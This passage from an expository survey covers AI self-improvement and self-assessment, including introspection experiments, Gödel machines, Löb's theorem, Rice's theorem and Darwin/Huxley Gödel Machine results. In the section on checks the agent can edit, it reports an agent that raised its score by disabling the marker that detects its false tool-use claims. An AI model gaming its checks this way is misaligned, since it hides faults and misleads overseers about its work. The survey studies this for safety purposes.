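Injected concepts are artificial, so a model might do better with states that occur in normal operation. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) takes its name from people's sense of where their limbs are. In each layer, some language models pass each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Geiping trained such models to answer questions like which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". He can check every answer exactly, and with up to 256 experts per layer, random guesses are rarely right.

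The models learned to answer most of Geiping's question types, including some about their next-token predictions and their uncertainty, without losing general ability. They failed to learn what share of the weight the leading expert received. Because the choice of expert depends partly on the word itself, a model could learn the usual expert for "cat" and answer without using its state. Geiping therefore reduced the reward for answers that a simple lookup table could supply. Small rounding differences also gave him a natural test, since they sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen although the text stays the same. The models named one of the two, but were in effect guessing which. When he overrode the choice of expert, the more fully trained models still answered above chance in most cases, so their reports seem to depend somewhat on the actual state.

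Training a model to report its states also changed those states. The top expert for a given word often differed before and after training, so labels recorded at the start would have taught the model outdated answers. Geiping therefore computed each label during the same pass he trained on. When the correct answer had changed by the end of training, the models mostly gave the current one.

Emotional self-ratings do much worse. Developers sometimes ask a model to rate its own state from 0 to 9, for instance when assessing model welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, across 100 ten-turn conversations. They read each probe during the model's last response before the rating question, and again at the point where the model began its answer.

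Asking the model for a rating disturbed the state the rating was supposed to measure, shifting the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the score just as much. Where ratings and probe scores had a clear positive relation, the score before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the score afterwards explained 13.6%. Martorell and Bianchi had asked each question in a side copy of the conversation, which keeps the disturbance from affecting the later conversation but not the answer.

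In one study, pushing activations along a probe's direction moved models' ratings of their own states by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings causally depend on something inside the model. Yet a rating matched the probe for its own concept better than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept. A causal link alone doesn't make a report a good measurement. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at rating the state that preceded the question. The study used one wording, compressed versions of the models, and probes that may pick up the emotion a text expresses rather than a separate internal state.

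### What training changed

The most valuable report from a self-modifying system would be about the effect of its own training. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples that showed a tendency, such as taking risks, but never described it. The models trained on risk-taking described themselves as risk-seeking when later asked about their attitude to risk, with no examples in the prompt. *Imprint Reader* (2026) calls this "partial awareness" of learned behaviour.

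In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models to report, as numbers, how much weight they gave to different attributes when making choices. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. They trained the models on 50 choices per character that followed those weights, but never included the weights in the data.

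They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the models' actual weights, which correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations that included no earlier choices, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the weights that models stated and those that guided the fine-tuned models' choices.

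| Model asked | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as an explanation, because a model that guessed what most buyers want would do no better than the original. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real weights, and 0.74 for about 55%. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is around 0.80.

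This is much stronger than anything Blandfort and Pawar found, but the models had just been trained intensively on a few precise preferences. Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new characters for whom they had not trained any preferences. For these characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.71 and 0.70 after the training on reports. That result is harder to interpret, since a general idea of what cereal Jean Valjean would like could guide both the choice and the report.

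The researchers leave open whether the models looked inward at all. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to state matching weights, much as someone might learn a habit and a description of it together. The two explanations predict the same answers until a later modification changes the choices but not the learned description, in which case the model would keep reporting the weights behind its earlier choices.

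Newer work trains a separate component to bring such changes into words. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the set-up. Write θ₀ for the weights of a base model and τᵢ for what one round of fine-tuning adds, so that the new model has weights

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

Researchers make many models, each with a known change τᵢ from the base model, and train one small add-on, an introspection adapter, that makes each model answer questions about its own τᵢ. They then attach the adapter to a model it wasn't trained on. *Imprint Reader* instead trains an outside reader to describe the weight update directly. In both cases people supply the labelled examples. A model with an adapter describes how it differs from the base model, so finding out how version seven differs from version six would require comparing two descriptions.

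### Comparing one version with the next

An unaided model runs on its present weights and holds no copy of its earlier ones, so if asked whether it has become more willing to take risks, it can at best report how willing it is now. To compare versions, the improvement loop has to ask each one the same questions and save the answers, or archive the old version and question it alongside the new one.

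A difference between a model's answers before and after training is ambiguous, because training can change how the model reports its states as well as the states themselves. Macar and colleagues ran the injection test on public checkpoints from each stage of training of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it claimed to detect an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one. Neither stage trained the model to detect injections.

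A model's tendency to refuse requests can also affect what it reports about itself. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. A developer who compared only the reports would see nearly six times as many detections from the modified model, although the injections were the same.

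The remedy is to recalibrate the reports for every version. Before trusting a new version's answers, a developer could inject known patterns, or train a copy on known preferences as Plunkett and colleagues did, and measure how often the reports are right. This requires correct answers that the loop can't change, so the self-reports still depend on information from outside the loop.

Calibration would also show that a reassuring answer is weak evidence. Suppose that one version in ten has an unwanted change, and that the model notices such changes as often as Opus 4.1 noticed injected concepts, 20% of the time with no false alarms. A report that something is wrong would then deserve immediate attention, but a report that nothing is wrong would lower the probability of an unwanted change only from 10% to about 8%.

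A lasting change to a model's weights is probably harder for the model to detect than an injected concept. An injected concept stands out against the model's usual processing, whereas a weight change alters that usual processing, so an anomaly detector inside the model may have nothing to detect. Self-reports are more promising as a source of hypotheses. If a model reports that it gives cost unexpectedly high priority, developers can test its behaviour for that priority, which runtime checks on its logs might not have been written to look for.

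## Approving a change by proof

The strictest standard for approving a change is a proof that it is an improvement. A proof covers every case its premises allow, including cases nobody thought to test, and a system can find it before running the new version. Zhang and colleagues left the evaluator in their self-rewriting program open, so it could accept changes on any grounds. Two decades earlier, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a system that accepts a change to itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

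### The Gödel machine step by step

The machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, runs for a lifetime of T steps. Its memory holds a clock, its inputs and outputs, and its software. At the start the software has two parts, which run side by side. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and the other is a proof searcher. The machine's goal is a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end:

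u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value.

The designer writes a set of axioms into the initial software. Besides the usual axioms of logic, arithmetic and probability, they cover three subjects:

- The machine: how each instruction changes the memory, and what the memory contained at the start, including the initial software itself. A program can hold this self-description for the same reason that a quine can print itself.
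- The environment: whatever the designer knows about how inputs respond to outputs. This may be as little as a set of possible probability distributions or as much as a complete prediction.
- The utility: the rewards and costs of events, including the cost of computing. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

The proof searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that build proofs. They can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or reading part of the memory and recording its contents with a time stamp, so they can't add an invalid step. Reading memory lets the machine learn a program's output by running it and use evidence from the world in its proofs. Before reading part of the memory, the machine checks that doing so won't alter it.

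Short techniques get most of the time. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique w whose assigned probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. If there are two possible instructions, a technique three instructions long has probability 1/8, so it gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. A technique ten instructions long gets its first step in phase 10.

While it searches, the machine also writes candidate programs that would change its software. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which says that at some time t₁

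u(run the candidate) > u(carry on unchanged)

When a technique proves such a theorem and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets a switch bit to 1, waits for t₁, and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may rewrite any of the software, including the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher.

In Schmidhuber's simplest example, pressing a lever earns the maximum reward at every step, but the initial problem solver starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A candidate that abandons the set-up and presses the lever forever is easy to approve, because no program could earn more per step and continuing the set-up loses at least the next step's reward. The machine only needs to prove that switching earns more total reward than continuing, which it can do without calculating either total.

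### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A system that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses this worry. If the machine's language can express the utility function and the axioms don't lead to a contradiction, then whenever the machine switches, switching has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce some other candidate.

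The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of carrying on unchanged, which includes continuing the search. It therefore already counts every candidate that the search would later find and adopt. If the machine would probably find a much better candidate within the hour, but switching now would prevent it from ever adopting that candidate, the target theorem for the present candidate would be false.

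"Optimal" therefore means better than what this machine would otherwise have done, not the best program anyone could write. A machine with a poor searcher might correctly prove that a mediocre rewrite is its best option, because it would find nothing better in the time it has left.

The guarantee also needs more than consistency, since consistent axioms can be false. Suppose an axiom states that the memory never fails, and the machine uses it to prove that deleting its backups is an improvement. The proof is valid and the axioms are consistent, but one faulty chip could make the rewrite a disaster. The axioms have to be true of the actual hardware and environment, and the machine can't establish that by proof alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rewards act as an external anchor because they come from outside the machine and it can't rewrite them. The text of the axioms is not protected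 from rewriting in this way.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful changes may therefore be impossible to prove useful from the machine's axioms, and the machine won't make them even with unlimited time. Limited time also rules out every change whose proof takes too long to find. Schmidhuber proves that his search is slower than the fastest suitable proof technique by at most a constant factor, but that constant is one divided by the technique's probability. For a technique of 100 instructions, each chosen from two options, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow searcher finds a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

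People do more without proof than Schmidhuber allows. He is not troubled by unprovable improvements because he thinks people can't do much where no proof exists either. Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent proved nothing about its edits, yet it roughly tripled the share of software issues it solved. To approve those edits, a Gödel machine would need axioms that connect results on past tasks with rewards on future ones, such as an axiom that both come from the same distribution. The machine's conclusion could then be no more reliable than that assumption.

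### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber observes that a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later self-modifications that the current one affects. He counts this as an advantage, since the machine needs no separate theory of how to improve its improver. But the proof must then establish something about changes that a future version will make for reasons it has not yet worked out.

The lever-pressing program doesn't raise this difficulty, because anyone can see what it will do. The difficulty arises when the successor continues to reason. Let T be the formal theory that the present system uses (T no longer stands for the machine's lifetime), and suppose that the successor will use the same theory. Call an action "safe" if it meets the system's requirements.

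1. The successor takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe.
2. The present system can prove this about the successor by inspecting its code. It therefore knows that if the successor does b, then T proves that b is safe.
3. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs a further principle: if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent theory T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves.

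So the present system can trust the successor's conclusion about b only if it can prove that conclusion itself. If it could prove the principle for every action, it could also prove every action safe, including harmful ones.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Add the assumption that φ is false, and call the enlarged theory T*. T* proves that T does not prove φ. It also proves that if T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction. T* therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

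A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be a theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. A system that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred handovers, the latest version reasons in T₀ and can't approve a successor that also reasons in T₀. Each version accepts fewer proofs than the one before, though it may be faster and better informed.

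Limited resources don't make the problem go away, because a modified form of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded time and memory.

### Trusting a successor one cannot simulate

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalize this runs into Löb's theorem.

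A repair from the same line of research, called parametric polymorphism, replaces the fixed number of handovers with an unspecified one. The theory contains a symbol K, which stands for some natural number but never says which, and the following principle:

If K > 0 and this theory proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1) is true.

Suppose each version has to prove that nothing will go wrong for the next K steps. The successor proves this from its own starting point. The present system may conclude only that nothing will go wrong for K − 1 steps after the handover, but adding the step before the handover gives the K steps it needed to cover. Every version can use the same theory, so the reasoning no longer weakens with each successor. However, the guarantee covers only K steps, and nobody has specified K. A goal with no time limit has to be reformulated to fit. The reasons for believing the theory also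 have to come from outside it.

Unrestricted trust would cause a different failure, which researchers call the procrastination paradox. A system might have to ensure that someone eventually presses a button, but prefer to delay. If it fully trusts its successor, it can reason that the successor will act only in ways that provably get the button pressed, so it can wait. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button. A good repair has to let a system trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that every version can leave the task to the next.

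A system usually can't fully simulate a successor worth building, since the successor will think of things that the present system can't. The present system therefore can't check the successor's actions one by one, and needs more abstract grounds for trusting its reasoning. A programmer whose chess program plays better than he does, for example, can't predict its moves but may have good reason to expect it to win. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is an agent's reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how to make that reasoning reliable.

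In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) move from proof to probability, where Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the same way. They define trust between versions of an agent: one version trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property tiles if earlier versions trust later ones to keep it. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they evaluate choices using their original beliefs, by what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation.

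In one version of the theory, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which specifies an action for every observation it might make. Demski and colleagues assume a fair world, where rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance and no version of the agent has to trust another. The result also allows ties, so the agent might still modify itself when both options have equal expected utility.

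A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time while uncertain about its other choices, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, choosing red is worth 5q dollars and choosing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, so it chooses red whenever q is above two-thirds.

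Demski and colleagues exclude such traps by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it also looks at least as good. They then prove that this agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action either. But they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They present these results as mathematical sketches.

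Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, offers a fuller account of how a reasoner could come to trust its future beliefs. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved, and revises them day by day. Its probabilities behave like market prices, and it must set them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Many good properties follow, including a form of self-trust. Roughly, for a statement φ, a later day m and a probability p,

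P_today(φ, given that P_m(φ) > p) ≳ p

where the symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as the days go by. If the inductor learns that it will later be at least 90% confident in φ, it becomes about 90% confident now, even though it hasn't seen the later reasoning. This is what Löb's theorem denies to a reasoner that insists on proof, and it is possible here because the inductor allows for a small chance of error.

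The guarantee holds in the long run, with no useful date by which the shortfall will be small. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on anything of practical size. This kind of self-trust concerns the beliefs the same algorithm will have after more computation. A self-modifying system needs to trust a successor with different code, and to trust its actions as well as its beliefs. To trust its actions, the system would also need a theory of how to choose actions.

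### Why no general test for improvement exists

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own theory's conclusions. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to properties of what programs compute, not how they are written or how fast they run. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property.

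Zhang and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to program improvement. If each program's utility depends only on what it computes, and some programs reach a given utility threshold while others don't, then no procedure that always finishes can correctly decide, for every program, whether it reaches the threshold.

No program can decide, for every proposed change, whether it is an improvement. Given any program P, we can build a candidate that runs P, discards the result, and then does exactly what some excellent program does. If P finishes, the candidate is as good as the excellent program, only slower. If P runs forever, the candidate never produces anything. A general test for improvement would therefore determine whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

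An evaluator that always gives a verdict must therefore sometimes accept a program that falls short or reject one that meets the standard. As long as its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never adopts a harmful change, but it passes over some good ones.

These results concern a single test for all programs. A system can still prove that a particular change is good, or restrict itself to changes it knows how to check. An optimizing compiler, for example, can use only rewriting rules that have been proved to preserve a program's outputs. If a routine takes one of a thousand possible inputs and has one second to answer, a tester can run it on all thousand. Schmidhuber similarly argues that a Gödel machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime, while Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs.

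Even a finite check can take too long to run. A routine with 64 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A proof can cover all of them at once if the code has a structure that the proof can use.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example of how much such structure helps. An agent is learning a rule from a teacher who always answers correctly, and it must determine when it no longer needs the teacher. It knows that the rule depends only on the last three binary digits of a number. The rule uses some of those digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise, which leaves eight possible rules.

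Suppose the true rule uses the last two digits, and the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6. The answers are 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the right would give the same three answers, so an agent with that rule would pass all three tests and still be wrong about 1. The question about 6 was wasted because the answers for 3 and 5 already determined its answer. If the agent asks about 1 instead of 6, only one rule fits the three answers, so the agent knows the right answer for every number.

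The proof depends on knowing in advance what kind of rule to expect. Lu shows that no algorithm can extract this knowledge from arbitrary program code, even when there are only two candidates. Suppose one program always answers 0, and the other answers 1 on input t if some computation has finished within t steps and 0 otherwise. Finding a test that separates them, or showing that they always agree, would require knowing whether the computation ever finishes.

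His experiments also compare requiring proof with requiring only statistical confidence. The agents learned larger rules of the same kind, with 8, 12 or 16 digits, and in the hardest condition only 1% of the inputs came from the full range. Agents that stopped once they were statistically confident of an error rate of at most 2% could drop the teacher in 91% of 600 trials, and their average error was about 0.3%. Agents that waited for proof from the inputs they happened to meet could drop the teacher in only 5% of trials before reaching the question limit. Those given a list of informative questions succeeded every time.

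### What self-editing cannot add

Lu shows more generally that a system can't escape these limits by rewriting itself, even into something that reasons in an entirely new way, as long as its outside resources stay the same. Let A be everything the system can consult, such as a database or a teacher, and let C(A) be the class of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can solve correctly on every input, given as much time and memory as it needs. However often the system revises its solver, its evaluator or the procedure that revises them, any problem the whole process can solve was already in C(A).

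The argument treats the system's entire changeable state as data. If a program with access to A can carry out each revision, then one fixed program can carry them all out in turn and run the resulting solver, however much the code changes along the way. Ashby made much the same point about machines whose rule specifies how the machine will change. The argument implies that the system can't edit itself into something that decides, for every program with access to A, whether that program finishes.

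The result does not limit practical improvement, as Lu stresses. A system might store answers to more and more questions and reply instantly where it once needed a week. It could still decide only the same problems in principle. Nearly everything people want from self-improvement, including speed, lower cost and fewer mistakes on the problems that come up, is possible within C(A).

New outside resources can enlarge the class only if they supply answers that no program with access to A could compute. A language model that runs on a digital computer with fixed settings and a time limit does not enlarge it, however useful the model is, because a program could compute its answers. A fixed file of training data does not enlarge it either, because a programmer could write the file into the program.

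Outside information can also be necessary for a simpler reason. Suppose a person privately chooses one of two goals, and everything the system can observe is the same in either case. Even if the system could solve the halting problem, it would lack the information to work out which goal the person chose, but a single truthful message would supply it.

The theorem covers processes that finish and give an answer. A system that may keep revising its answers can do more, in a limited sense. To decide whether a program ever finishes, it can answer no, run the program, and change the answer to yes if the program finishes. It revises its answer at most once and ends up with the right one for every program. But while the answer is no, the system cannot in general determine whether that answer is final. A self-improving system could likewise reach a correct version of itself without being able to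 certify that it had.

### Whether Tarski's theorem rules out self-assessment

People often use Alfred Tarski's 1930s theorem on the undefinability of truth to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that self-assessment is impossible. They reason that to assess itself, a system would have to judge in its own language which statements about itself are true, but Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth.

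Tarski's theorem says that no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic satisfies

True("φ") if and only if φ

for every sentence φ of that language, where "φ" is a number that encodes the sentence. If there were such a formula, one could construct a sentence that says of itself that it is not true. It would be true exactly if it were not.

The theorem rules out a single definition of truth that works for every sentence, but self-assessment normally requires much less. A program can run a copy of itself on a hundred multiplication problems, compare the answers with the correct products, and report that it got 93 right. Each comparison is a finite calculation, so the program doesn't need a definition of truth for its whole language. Arithmetic can also define truth for limited classes of its own sentences, such as those with at most a fixed number of alternations between "for all" and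 "there exists".

Tarski's remedy was to define truth for one language in a richer one. An evaluator can do this for the component it evaluates, although the richer language still cannot define its own truth. An outside evaluator using the system's language could not define truth for that language either, so if this limit ruled out assessment from within, it would also rule out assessment from outside.

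Tarski's theorem rules out an evaluator that correctly judges every sentence in its own language, including sentences about its own verdicts. A system that claimed to certify everything it could say about itself would run into this limit, but one that scores itself on a hundred multiplication problems is far from it. Whether those problems represent the work that matters is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

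## Approving a change by test score

A Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but most useful changes can't be proved in practice to be improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with a test. The system makes a change, tests the result on programming problems, and uses the score to decide how much more work to put into it. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the underlying model, and the easiest way to find out is to test the agent with the tool.

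### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts with a single coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a language model whose weights stay the same throughout. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. The system then runs for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

An iteration begins with a random draw that picks a parent from the archive. An agent's weight in the draw depends on α, the share of test tasks it solved, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

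w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of its tasks and about 0.047 if it solves 20%. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight drops to 0.045, and the weaker agent becomes slightly more likely to be the next parent. Any agent that still fails some task keeps a nonzero chance of being chosen.

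A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and describes one general improvement as a software issue. The parent works on this issue as it would on any other programming task, but it edits a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

The child first attempts ten tasks, as a cheap check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive. Sixty tasks cost about $350, so testing in stages saves money on weak agents. It also measures the strongest agents most accurately.

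Finally, the child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. About half of the children met this condition. Robeyns and colleagues' agent, by contrast, always continued from the best version so far.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues openly base the whole design on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a programming task.

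### How much self-improvement contributed

The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The winning agent could view and replace individual lines, and it made several attempts at a task before a model picked the best one. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

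The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They also ran everything on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, where the original agent solved 14.0% of a 50-task sample.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
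| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about recursive self-improvement. When the original agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Most of the rise therefore needed only a search over possible changes, and letting improved agents edit themselves added the other 11 points. The SWE-bench comparison appears to rest on one run of each version, so the size of that contribution is uncertain. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point lead is unlikely to be luck.

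Some of the changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot had used o3-mini on that benchmark, and when either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini, it beat the starting agent by only a little over one point.

Later experiments have surpassed these scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks, using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its method gives the editing agent more evidence to compare, such as another agent's attempt at the same task. But the starting agent in that experiment already solved 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks, so better models account for much of the progress since 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine's method has also scored higher since 2025, reaching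 86.7% as the rival method in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

### Checks the agent can edit

The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and way of working. They could not edit the language model's weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents, or the sandbox and time limits. (A later system, Hyperagents, opens the improvement procedure to editing as well.)

While they worked, the agents also could not see the private tests that decide whether a SWE-bench task is solved. But o1 saw those tests when it diagnosed a failure, so its suggestions could in principle have included answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

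Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a separate experiment in which an agent was asked to reduce its false claims about using tools. The agent raised its score by disabling the marker used to detect those claims, instead of correcting the fault.

A better score is weak evidence of a repair if the agent can edit the check that produces it. Telling the agent to leave the check alone doesn't solve the problem, because tampering still earns a higher score. The archive's record of every edit exposed the change. Unlike the score, the record served as the external anchor because it lay outside the code the agent could rewrite. Similarly, *SelfSearch* (2026) lets its agent edit its whole repository but keeps the records of the agent's actions and the limits on its resources out of reach.

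### Whether good agents have good descendants

A tamper-proof check may still measure the wrong thing. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption that agents with higher scores are better starting points for further improvement. For each agent in the finished family trees from three methods, they looked up the best score any of its descendants had reached. They then measured how well each method's selection criterion had predicted that score.

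| What predicts the best descendant | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, Robeyns and colleagues' method | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Pooled results of descendants, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These figures are correlations, weighted by the number of tests behind each agent's prediction. A correlation of 0.285 means an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

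The advantage of pooling is less clear than the table suggests. If every agent counts equally, the correlation for pooling falls to 0.512 on SWE-bench, compared with 0.444 and 0.406 for the agents' own scores, though it rises to 0.873 on Polyglot. Each row of the table also comes from a different family tree. Noise may explain part of the weak correlation for the agents' own scores, because a score on a few dozen tasks is an imprecise measure even of an agent's present ability.

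The pooled results also contain information that an agent's own score lacks, since they use some of its descendants to predict how well others will do. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the entire branch containing its best descendant. But this information is available only after the descendants exist.

### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is a common ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals form one, and primates form a smaller one within it. The biologist Julian Huxley used the concept in the 1950s, hence the name of the machine. Wang and colleagues define the clade metaproductivity of an agent a as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

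CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over every a′ in the final clade of a ]

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. The formula assumes that the search correctly picks the best agent at the end. Nobody can observe the expected value during the search, so the search uses an estimate, the pooled success rate. This is the number of tests that the agent and all its descendants have passed so far, divided by the number they have taken. The best-descendant scores behind the correlations above are a separate measure that could be calculated only after the search ended.

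Suppose the archive contains two agents, A and B:

| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 90 of 200 | 150 of 300, or 50% |
| B | 50 of 100 | 130 of 200 | 180 of 300, or 60% |

A is the better parent by its own score, but B is better by the pooled rate, because edits to B have tended to produce good agents, while edits to A have tended to produce worse ones.

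The pooled rate is an average, but the definition concerns the best member of the clade. Suppose A has two descendants, one that passed 80 of 100 tests and one that passed 10 of 100. A's clade already contains an agent that solves 80% of its tasks, so preferring B could be a mistake. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that are doing well. If A's stronger descendant takes another 200 tests and passes 160, A's pooled rate rises to 310 of 500, or 62%, and A overtakes B.

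The machine chooses which agent to edit by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying uncertain options against using good ones. It doesn't just take the agent with the highest rate, because a rate based on few tests may be wrong. For each agent, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that the results of that agent's clade make plausible, then edits the agent with the highest draw. Early in the search, with the results in the table, A would beat B less than 1% of the time. As Darzi and colleagues point out, a new agent has no results, so its draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the edit did. It would therefore beat B about 40% of the time.

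The machine also decides separately when to create agents and when to test them. It tests an agent on one task at a time, so an agent that fails its first few tasks need not be tested on dozens more. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents it already has, where N is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

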